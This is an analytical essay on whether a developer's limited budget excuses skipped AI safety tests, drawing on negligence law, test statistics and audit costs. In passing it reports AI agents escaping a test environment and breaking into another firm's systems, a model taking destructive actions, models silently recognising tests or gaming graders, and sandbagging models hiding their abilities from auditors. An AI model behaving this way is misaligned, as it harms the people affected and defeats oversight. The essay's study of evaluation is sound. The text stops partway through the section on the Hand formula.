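# Resource constraints as a defense for inadequate AI safety testing

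## What safety testing is and four ways it can be called unaffordable

Companies that build AI models test them for dangerous abilities and behavior before release, and often afterwards. The tests take money, computing power and staff time, so every developer leaves some tests unrun. If a released model causes harm and a skipped test would have caught the problem, the developer may say that it lacked the resources to run that test. Courts and regulators then have to decide whether this feasibility claim should count in the developer's favor.

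A developer in this sense is any organization that trains a model, or substantially modifies one, and decides on its release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a similar definition for the most capable systems, covering firms that train a model from scratch and firms that significantly extend someone else's. The breadth matters because a company of five people can take a large model that another firm built, train it further on its own data, and release a product with risks comparable to those of a giant's product, on a much smaller budget.

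### The tests and the people who run them

An evaluation is any planned test of what a model can do or tends to do. Capability evaluations measure what it can do. When developers release a model, they publish a report on its tests, called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a typical capability evaluation, which tested whether the model could help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to design a new one.

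Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully. In June 2026, Anthropic had its own staff attack the safeguards that block help with hacking in an earlier model (Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5). It also ran a bug bounty, a reward for outsiders who find a way through, and let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, try. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model concluded that breaking the safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

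Every such test samples a model's behavior, and coverage is the share of situations arising in use that the sample represents. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 queries that real users had put to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' queries. Kaur cautions that these were ordinary users, so the test prompts may be closer to what attackers type, and knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

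Coverage can also fail when a test leaves out the software that surrounds a model in use, such as tools and standing instructions. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that the same surrounding software raised one model's score on one measure to the top of the scale and left another model's score unchanged. Even a careful developer can run into this kind of gap. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign and called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated rather than human.

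An interpretability audit examines a model's internal activity as well as its outputs. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task. The analysis indicated that the model represented those actions as transgressive while taking them. Anthropic also found that the model often registered that it was being tested but did not always say so. A tester who reads only the outputs could miss both findings.

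How much an audit of this kind adds seems to depend on the fault. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. The team with the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and training data found it, while the team that could only send the model questions did not. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an automated auditor that searched for biases researchers had planted in models. All three internal tools helped it find racial bias, but one made it worse at finding age bias.

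A safety case is an argument in which an operator uses evidence, including test results, to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers have brought the method to AI from nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic's published reasoning about alignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions) is close to a safety case. In 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

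Developers do most of this work themselves. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house and used outside groups for others, including the independent evaluator METR. Kierans and colleagues object that such arrangements leave the checking largely to the companies or to evaluators the companies hire. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

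Outside investigators also have to work on the developer's terms. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, they could pursue only seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. A developer can give investigators more time and access at little expense, though perhaps at some risk to its trade secrets. If it doesn't, it would be strange to accept its later defense that nobody had the means to investigate.

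### Four meanings of "we could not afford it"

The developer may mean that the test cost too much for the harm it would prevent, no matter who paid. This is a claim of disproportionate cost. For example, a company might release a model that sorts e-mail into folders. A red-teaming campaign would have cost $2 million, and the worst fault it could have caught was a tendency to misfile invoices, which costs customers about $50,000 in late fees. Someone can check this claim by comparing the cost of the test with the harm, without seeing the company's accounts.

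Inability to pay means that a developer doesn't have the money for a test, however much good the test would do. Suppose four people adapt a freely available model to answer patients' questions about their medicines. Having pharmacists red-team it would cost $400,000 and prevent harm worth far more than that, but they have only $150,000. The missing resource can also be people. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), finding out whether today's alignment techniques (the methods for making models behave as intended) will still work on more capable models would take substantial experimental resources and expertise comparable to that of senior alignment researchers. A developer could have the money for such a test and still be unable to find anyone to run it.

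A developer may also say it lacks the time to test. It has the money and the testers, but the evaluation takes eight weeks and a rival will launch in three. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that industry insiders say the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. But developers normally choose their own release dates. In 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model's capabilities had grown so much. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported slowing part of their training to improve safety.

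So a developer that says it had no time to test is usually making a claim about what the delay would have cost. If the delay would have lost it sales, the developer is claiming disproportionate cost. If it would have run out of cash before the eight weeks were up, it is claiming inability to pay. In a few cases the developer is short of time rather than money, such as when it must urgently repair a model that attackers are already exploiting.

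Technical infeasibility means that no known method would have found the problem at any price. For example, a model might behave well in every test and then, months later, start disabling the monitoring software on a customer's network. Cotra writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. A developer that relies on this defense denies that there was any test to skip, so its budget is not at issue. The claim therefore overlaps with the causation argument that additional safety measures could not have prevented the injury, which Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, expects to see in lawsuits.

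Developers can overstate this claim. Kaur calculates that for a harm rarer than about 14 in a million trials, even a clean result on 100,000 fixed test prompts would not halve the odds that the model is the riskier of two candidates, one twice as dangerous as the other. This limit applies to one method at one budget. Testers who adapt their attacks as they go can, in principle, learn far more from each attempt. Finding a harm was technically infeasible only if no method could have found it, so showing that no benchmark could have done so is not enough.

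The same developer can make one of these claims truthfully and another falsely. The four people with the medicines chatbot are telling the truth when they say they did not have $400,000, but it would be false to add that the test was not worth its price or that nobody knew how to run one. If a company with billions in the bank had made the e-mail sorter, it could truthfully say that the test was not worth $2 million, but not that it lacked the money. Because "unaffordable" can mean any of these things, a developer can prove one claim and get credit for another.

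### Justification, excuse and the duty to pay

Even if the claim is true, it remains open what the developer gains by it. *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, a short essay by the legal philosopher John Gardner, starts with the answers people might give when asked why they hit someone. A man who was defending himself offers a justification, because he claims that hitting was the right thing to do. A man who lost his temper after an afternoon of goading offers an excuse, because he admits that hitting was wrong but claims it was an understandable human reaction. A third man, whose new medicine left him with no idea what he was doing, denies responsibility altogether, and it is hard to imagine a company that plans its releases doing the same.

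If a test's cost is disproportionate, that justifies skipping it. Nobody, rich or poor, should have run the test on the e-mail sorter. Inability to pay can at most excuse skipping a test, because it matters only if the test was worth running.

A developer that releases a model without testing its safety has made two decisions, to skip the test and to release the model anyway. Lack of money explains the first decision but not obviously the second, since a developer needs no testing budget to hold a model back. The same is true when testing is technically infeasible. It makes little sense to blame a developer for failing to run a test that did not exist, but one can still blame it for releasing a model it knew it could not check.

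Lack of time is harder to classify. Gardner discusses a similar case, in which a fire engine runs a red light on its way to a fire and causes a serious accident. The driver may have acted rightly in an emergency, or only understandably under pressure. Gardner thinks legal systems might differ on this, and that the same system might decide either way depending on details such as the driver's speed.

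The classification matters in practice because some branches of law accept excuses and others mostly do not. Goldberg (2015) observes in *Inexcusable Wrongs* that tort law, under which victims sue wrongdoers for compensation, "has little patience for excuses", whereas criminal law recognizes duress and provocation. Contract law arguably excuses a party whose performance has become commercially impracticable, according to *Goldberg marks his appointment as Eli Goldston Professor of Law*, Harvard Law School's account of a lecture on the same theme. Gardner points out that an excuse that fails as a defense may still reduce a punishment. A developer that says it lacked the money for testing may therefore do better before an authority setting a fine than against an injured user seeking compensation.

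Even someone whose actions were justified may still have to pay compensation. In November 1905 the steamship Reynolds finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, in a wind of 50 miles an hour. No tug could come out, so the crew kept the ship tied up and replaced each line as it wore through. The waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), a majority of the Supreme Court of Minnesota found that the crew had shown good judgment, but that the ship's owners still had to pay because they had saved their ship at the dock owners' expense.

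It is unclear how far this applies to an untested model. The majority stressed that the crew had deliberately held the ship where it did the damage, and added that the owners would have owed nothing if the lines had broken without negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock. Two judges still dissented, reasoning that a master who takes due care is not at fault and that the damage was an inevitable accident. A developer that skips a test risks other people's safety, which seems worse than letting a ship drift without negligence but less deliberate than holding one against a dock. The narrower lesson does apply, which is that a court can find that a defendant acted rightly and still make it pay for the damage.

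### Two tests and two developers

An invented case makes it easier to compare how different bodies of law treat these claims. Two developers are each about to release the same model. Each release has a 3% chance of causing $600 million in harm to other people, so the expected harm (probability times size) is $18 million.

Test A costs $4 million and cuts the chance of harm to 2%. Running Test B afterward costs another $15 million and cuts the chance to 1%. Both prices include fixing the problems the tests find, because testing lowers the chance of harm only if the developer fixes them.

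| Tests run | Total cost | Chance of harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 3% | $18 million |
| Test A | $4 million | 2% | $12 million |
| Tests A and B | $19 million | 1% | $6 million |

Each test reduces expected harm by $6 million, whichever developer runs it. The larger developer has $10 billion in yearly revenue, so both tests together would cost it less than one day's revenue. The smaller developer has $3 million in total assets. It could not pay for Test A even if it sold everything it owned, and if the harm occurred, its assets would cover half of one percent of the loss.

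In a real dispute, nobody would know these figures this precisely, and most people able to estimate them would work for the developer.

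## What a testing budget can and cannot reveal

An outsider can work out some figures without the developer's help. For example, the number of runs in a test limits how rare a fault the test can catch, and simple arithmetic gives that limit.

### How many clean runs rule out a harm

Suppose a model does something harmful in a fraction p of the situations it meets. Testers draw n situations independently from the same mix and run the model once in each. Any one run comes out clean with probability 1 − p, so all n come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no harm want to know whether they were merely lucky. The usual standard, 95% confidence, requires that a model with a harm rate of p would have produced such a clean series at most 5% of the time:

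(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the testers need about 3/p clean runs, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

The table uses an assumed cost of $2 for each automated run, in which a program sends a prompt and another model grades the answer. The assumed cost is $200 for a long agent run, in which the model works through a big task with tools, or for a session with a human tester.

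| Harm rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Automated runs at $2 | Long runs or human sessions at $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about $600 | about $60,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about $6,000 | about $600,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about $60,000 | about $6 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about $600,000 | about $60 million |

Halving the failure rate that testers want to rule out doubles the cost of automated runs. Going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 adds $600, while going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000 adds $600,000. If one run produces a harmful result, testers need 473 runs instead of 299 to show that the rate is below 1 in 100. If the developer then repairs the model, the count strictly speaking starts again, because the earlier runs were of a different model.

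Whether a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 matters depends on how often people use the model. At ten million uses a day, it means a hundred harms a day, and at a thousand uses a day, it means one about every hundred days. To show that a model will cause less than one harm, on average, over its next N uses, testers need about 3N clean runs, and nobody is going to do that many for a popular product.

The four-person team with the medicines chatbot had $150,000. That would buy 75,000 automated runs, enough to rule out a rate of one dangerous answer per 25,000 conversations if a program could recognize a dangerous answer as well as a pharmacist can. Alternatively, it would buy 750 human sessions at $200 each, enough to rule out only a rate of 1 in 250. So even if the team couldn't afford pharmacists, it could still afford automated testing.

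### How far a clean result should change anyone's mind

Ruling out a rate with 95% confidence is not the same as being 95% sure that a model is safe. How sure anyone should be also depends on what they had reason to think beforehand. Kaur builds this in by comparing two candidates, a risky model with harm rate p and an acceptable one with a lower rate rp, where r is usually one half. The risky model gets through n runs cleanly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ and the acceptable one with probability (1 − rp)ⁿ. Dividing the one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

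Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

The new odds that the model is the risky one equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio Λ. If Λ is 1, the clean result leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose someone tests a model on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be risky or acceptable. If the risky rate is 1 in 100, Λ is about 0.07, and a clean result should lower the probability that the model is risky from 50% to about 7%. If the risky rate is 1 in 1,000, Λ is 0.77, and the probability falls only to about 44%.

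The earlier limit for fixed test prompts, about 1.4 in 100,000, follows from the same formula. For small p, Λ is roughly e^(−np(1 − r)). Setting Λ and r to one half and n to 100,000 gives p ≈ 0.693 / 50,000, or about 1.4 in 100,000.

At $2 a run, the 100,000 runs behind this boundary would cost $200,000. The larger of the two developers in the hypothetical case could easily afford $2 million, which would pay for a million runs and lower the boundary to 1.4 in a million. A developer that cites Kaur's boundary to show technical infeasibility would therefore be making a claim about money.

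Kaur's rule is that the worse an unsafe release is compared with a needless delay, the stronger the evidence has to be, and so the lower Λ should be. A regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse, and who starts from even odds, should want a Λ of 0.01. That takes 915 clean runs (about $1,800 if automated) at a harm rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 (about $18,000) at 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 (about $184,000) at 1 in 10,000.

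Existing test suites are smaller than most of these numbers. Kaur examined eight of them, with 250 to 2,100 prompts each. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100, but none has the 2,995 needed for 1 in 1,000. A model that causes harm once in 1,000 runs would show no harm on AdvBench 59% of the time. Comparing two models takes even more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model halves a harm rate of 1 in 100, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model, and the best of the eight suites gives them a 59% chance. Comparing these suites with the required numbers is only a rough guide, because that suite is a multiple-choice quiz about safety and another counts needless refusals. The harm rates are also assumed, because few developers have published measured ones.

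A developer that ran only AdvBench could have bought enough additional prompts to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for about $5,000. It is hard to imagine a developer that could not have afforded that.

### Why a discriminating test is worth thousands of prompts

The same formula applies to a team of skilled attackers, using the rates at which their whole campaign would succeed against risky models and against acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, the campaign draws out harmful behavior from 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, Λ is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, an undirected test needs about 4,400 clean prompts to reach the same Λ, which would cost $8,800.

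For a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, the undirected test would need about 440,000 prompts, costing $880,000. A $500,000 campaign by expert attackers could be better value if it were just as good at telling systems with so rare a fault from those without it. That assumption is very uncertain, because Kaur chose the 90% and 10% figures to illustrate the mathematics and did not measure them on a real campaign.

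Attackers who break almost every model are not much use for telling risky models from acceptable ones. If attackers succeed against 90% of risky models and 85% of acceptable ones, five separate failures by them are weaker evidence of safety than one failure of the discriminating campaign. An attack success rate is therefore nearly meaningless unless testers also know how often the same attack works on an acceptable model. To find out, they have to try the attack on reference models, at least one with the fault and one without. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models with a known fault but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them.

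A campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts the attackers send, because they choose each prompt based on the model's last answer. A developer that reports "50,000 adversarial prompts" from ten campaigns has run ten trials.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

All the counts above assume independent runs, but test prompts are often far from independent. Test writers work from templates and paraphrases, and a model that handles one version of a request safely will tend to handle the others safely too. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so it takes about 1,017 prompts to provide as much evidence as 299 independent ones. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but nobody disputes that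 such correlation lowers the effective number of prompts.

The test prompts also have to come from the same mix as real use, and the earlier comparison with users' queries showed that they often don't. If all the harm occurs in situations that the test almost never samples, a clean result sets no upper limit on harm in use, and paying for more prompts of the same kind doesn't fix this.

The grader also affects how many runs are needed. If it detects only half of the harmful answers, the harm is in effect half as common, and testers need twice as many runs to find it. Improving the grader can cost less than running more prompts. Similarly, Kaur points out that a stricter judge that also flags borderline answers counts more events, which can make testing feasible for a harm that would otherwise be too rare to find.

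A model that recognizes tests is a more serious problem. If it behaves unusually well in nine out of ten test runs because it recognizes them as tests, only the tenth is evidence of how it behaves in use, and testers need ten times as many runs to get the same amount of evidence. If it recognizes every test, more runs don't help, because they only measure more precisely how the model behaves when tested.

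Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They found signs that the model took some situations for tests without saying so. These signs appeared more often in test transcripts than in real traffic, and they became rarer when the researchers rewrote the test inputs to look more realistic. Realism can therefore restore some of a test's value, but it costs money because someone has to build convincing files, tools and simulated customers.

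### Repeats and variants

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured what a developer misses by asking each question only once, as a tight budget encourages. Its 544 questions are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They come in 136 families of four, and each family tests the same skill while varying the names, order or layout. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times, for a total of 3,264 runs per model.

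The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then asked how often a model would be right on all 16 attempts at a family of questions, four per question. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. Scores fell further for lower-ranked models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on single tries, only 6.6 points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, but on the stricter measure it scored 63.0% and the leader 92.4%.

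Repeating a question can reveal an intermittent fault that a single try would miss, but even a hundred repeats will not reveal a fault that shows up only in a different wording. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. Repeating a question four times lowered GPT-6.2 Astra's score by just 0.3 points, and nearly all of its losses came from moving between variants. For a model that steady, a developer with money for four runs should use them on four wordings.

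One family of spatial puzzles shows how much results can depend on which variant a tester chooses. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three variants together produced only 11 failures. A tester who had picked one of those three would probably have passed most of the models.

The questions are harmless, and Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had failed during development, so these percentages don't carry over to dangerous behavior, though the lesson about design probably does. Following that lesson is fairly inexpensive. At the assumed price of $2 per run, asking 136 questions once costs $272, and asking all four versions of each question six times takes 3,264 runs and costs about $6,500. The true cost may be much lower, because $2 is a high price for one run of a question about everyday objects such as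 coffee mugs.

### What different kinds of testing cost

Researchers tend to report the effort a test took, in runs or hours, but not its cost. Their figures still allow rough cost estimates for the main kinds of testing.

Automated red-teaming is getting cheaper relative to human red-teaming, at least for companies able to build the tools. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method that would find at least as many serious ways around its chemical and biological safeguards as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounties combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September, and declared the goal met in October. Anthropic judged its own success, but if the result holds up, a company with such a system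 can use it to repeat an expensive human exercise whenever it changes a model.

Expert human testing costs more and is harder to repeat. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team at the UK AI Security Institute 160 person-hours, and later another 80, to examine five models. At $200 an hour, the two rounds would cost $48,000, excluding the time the team spent preparing its methods, which did not count toward the limit. The outside investigation at OpenAI that Goyal and colleagues describe took three researchers six days, which would cost about $29,000 at the same rate and eight hours a day. A developer with billions in revenue can hardly call either sum prohibitive, and even a firm with $3 million in total assets could pay it, though with difficulty.

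Biology uplift trials are more expensive. An uplift trial measures how much a model helps by comparing people who attempt a task with it against people who attempt the task without it. Suppose 20% succeed unaided and 40% succeed with the model. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One $200 session per person would cost $32,000, but laboratory work can take days, and ten sessions per person would cost $320,000. If the model raised success only from 20% to 30%, the trial would need about 290 people in each group, and ten sessions per person would cost almost $1.2 million. Small uplifts are much more expensive to detect than large ones, and a developer can easily run a trial too small to detect them.

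Long agent evaluations have the same problem as human sessions. At $200 a run, it takes $60,000 to rule out a fault that appears in 1 of 100 tasks. Most developers will never come close to ruling out a fault that appears in 1 of 10,000 by repetition alone, so they have to choose the tasks well.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been dropping about 13-fold a year. If the price of an automated run fell at that pace, the $600,000 test for a harm of 1 in 100,000 would cost about $46,000 after one year. A developer that cites cost as a defense should therefore quote the price on the day it decided to release the model and, if the model was still on sale a year later, perhaps also explain why it did not run the test then.

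But the saving applies to a fixed level of ability, and developers mostly need to test their newest models on longer tasks. If a run becomes 13 times as long, the saving is gone. Repeats and variants can also multiply the number of runs by 24, as they did in Humanity's First Exam. Testers can't always save money by letting the model reason less, because this can noticeably change its performance. Kelly and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, scored 80.5% on their strict measure when it reasoned at length and 63.1% when it reasoned briefly. The saving also doesn't lower the hourly cost of hiring experts such as pharmacists.

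### How an interpretability audit proceeds

When more test runs would add little because a model recognizes tests or hides its capabilities, a developer can examine the model's internal activity. An interpretability audit usually begins like any other investigation, with the auditor talking to the model, noticing something odd, forming a hypothesis and testing it. Tools that read or alter the internal activity provide more clues during this process.

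As a language model processes text, it holds its working state in long lists of numbers called activations. Auditors can use tools called sparse autoencoders to break an activation into components that people can label, such as "government regulation". They can also use steering, which adds numbers to the activations to push the model toward, say, honesty, and compare the model's answers before and after.

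Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a tool that turns activations into English. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in a few paragraphs, and a second, shortened copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both copies scored higher when the rebuilt activation was closer to the original. Anthropic says it used this indirect method because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the description can't be graded directly. By the end of training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

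To check that the descriptions were related to the model's behavior, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The descriptions suggested that the model already planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted the edited description back into numbers and fed the difference into the model. About half the time, the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house". So the descriptions capture something that drives the model's output, though incompletely.

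An early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions indicated that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The team then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with answers in the original language. A tester reading only outputs would have found the fault just as quickly, but the audit helped find the cause, which a developer needs to know to repair the fault properly.

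The tool's descriptions can also be wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, it might name a king the text never mentions. The researchers found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were false, and that a claim repeated across neighboring words was more likely to be true. In their case studies, they used other methods to confirm what the tool suggested, and a careful auditor has to budget for that work too.

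### What experiments with planted faults found

Researchers test audits by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether someone else can find it. In the hidden-objective exercise mentioned earlier, three of the four human teams succeeded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tested automated auditors on the same model. Auditors with the text-description tool did better than those with other tools, and they could succeed without seeing the training data, which the successful human teams had been able to search.

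Testing a single model with a single fault reveals little about audits in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. For example, one model subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An automated auditor, running on a small Anthropic model, questioned each one until it had written about 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The auditor then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if one of them was right.

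Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best aid raised this to 58.0% without access to the target model's internals. With this aid, a helper model wrote many varied text openings outside the usual chat format, and the auditor read how the target continued them.

Tools that read or alter internal activity did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On the models that had learned concealment best, the auditor did slightly worse with these tools than with plain conversation. One tool, which steered models toward honesty, was harmful overall, partly because the steered models misled the auditor by reporting faults they did not have.

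A tool's average success rate can differ greatly from its success rate on a particular model. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the auditor succeeded once in 16 attempts through conversation, eight times with a sparse autoencoder, 14 times with a tool that answers questions about activations, and 15 times with varied prompts and no internal access. On the models that flattered Anthropic's researchers, none of the internal tools helped, while a method that made the model write the user's side of the conversation worked almost every time. No single tool is reliable on every model, so a developer that runs only one may miss a problem that another would have found.

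These audits are cheap to run. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 sets of tools 16 times each on every model. Those 208 attempts would cost $416 per model at the assumed $2 each, and about $42,000 even at $200 each. Building the tools can cost more, because the text-description method requires a developer to train two additional models nearly as large as the one under study. But a small firm that adapts an openly available model may be able to use existing tools. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder that another company had published for the original model, and it still worked to some extent on the altered versions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have also published their code and finished tools for popular open models.

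Real audits may go worse than these, because the auditor knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. All 56 models had a planted fault, so the experiment could not measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a sound model. The researchers add that planted behaviors may leave clearer traces than faults that emerge on their own. However, the auditor was a small model from 2025, and a stronger one would probably use the same tools better.

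Taylor and colleagues included sound models in their study. One team at the institute prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they concealed their abilities during evaluations, and the other three were sound but had distracting habits, such as frequent double negatives. The testing team had 160 person-hours and access to the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly judged all three sound models to be sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

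The score comes from a single team facing opponents who set out to fool it, so it doesn't estimate how audits usually go. It is still evidence against assuming that a few weeks of expert attention will settle whether a model is hiding something. In the same experiment, training a sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test question was enough to restore its full performance. This worked less well as a detector, because the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging. But a developer that needs to know what its model can do, and not whether the model was hiding it, can take this step with very few resources. Full performance might be harder to restore in models that start sandbagging on their own than in ones that researchers trained to do it.

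### Interpretability in the tests of 2026

Anthropic now uses these methods before it releases models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took part in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and the audit of Claude Mythos Preview found that the model reasoned about how graders would score its work without saying so. The analysis of Mythos 5's destructive actions, described earlier, is part of the same line of work. In each case, the developer studied its own model with tools that few outsiders could have applied to it.

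The need for such audits is growing, because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. As this continues, tests that rely on reading what a model writes will tend to catch less for the same money.

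In that update, from December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted from its long-standing aim of explaining neural networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier. Lindsey writes that problems are becoming harder to catch from a model's written output, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect internal activity directly. In the experiments with planted faults, such tools sometimes led auditors to faults that conversation had missed, but they also missed many and raised false alarms. So a developer that skipped an interpretability audit in 2026 missed a useful source of leads, though an audit that found nothing should not have been very reassuring.

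### Cheap, dear and futile omissions

A developer could run 2,995 varied prompts to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, ask its model 136 important questions in four versions six times each, and make 208 attempts with an automated auditor. These 6,467 runs would cost about $13,000 at $2 each, less than half of one percent of the $3 million available to the smaller developer in the invented case. Staff time to write the prompts and read the failures would add to the cost, perhaps several times over, but a company that skipped all of these tests can't plausibly blame its budget. Nor can it blame its budget for not trying to unlock hidden abilities with a single demonstration, at least if it can train the model.

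Adequate uplift trials, expert campaigns with proper reference models, and thousands of long agent runs cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so a small developer that says it could not afford them is probably telling the truth. New interpretability tools for the largest models are likely this expensive too, though only the largest developers need to build them.

Some tests, including a few cheap ones, would probably have found nothing. If a fault appears once in 100,000 runs, running AdvBench once for $1,040 will miss it 99.5% of the time, and running 100,000 prompts for $200,000 will still miss it more than a third of the time. More prompts would not have helped with a model that recognized every test, or with sandbagging models like those at the UK institute, which had learned to imitate a weaker model convincingly.

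Hindsight makes skipped tests look like worse omissions than they were. Once a harm has happened, anyone can write the prompt that triggers it and run it for $2, but before the release the testers would have had to think of that prompt among millions of others. Whether a skipped test would have prevented a particular injury therefore depends on which prompts a competent tester would have chosen at the time, and a victim who sues may have to prove that the test would have prevented the injury.

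## Negligence: when the cost of a precaution excuses its omission

Someone who sues a developer for negligence in an American or English court has to show that each of four things is more likely than not: that the developer owed them a duty of care (duty), that it took less care than it should have (breach), that this lack of care caused the harm (causation), and that the harm is of a kind courts compensate (damage).

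Duty and damage seldom depend on a developer's testing budget. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone, including AI developers, owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk. Bodily injury and property damage count as damage, though Choi notes that courts often dismiss claims for purely economic losses, such as lost profits. A feasibility claim matters mainly for breach, where the court decides how much testing was enough, and for causation, where it decides whether more testing would have helped.

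### The Hand formula

On January 4, 1944, a barge carrying flour broke loose from a pier in New York, drifted into a tanker's propeller and sank. A tug's crew had adjusted the barge's mooring lines badly. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but no one was on board to call for help because the attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. The barge's owner wanted full compensation, so the court had to decide whether leaving the barge unattended was negligent too.

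In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into this formula. He reasoned that because the harbor was crowded and the work hurried, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. He made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", he left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night.

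Few precautions remove a risk completely. The formula therefore makes most sense in a marginal form, which compares the cost of one more precaution with the harm that this precaution would prevent. If the precaution lowers the probability of harm from P₀ to P₁, omitting it is negligent when

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

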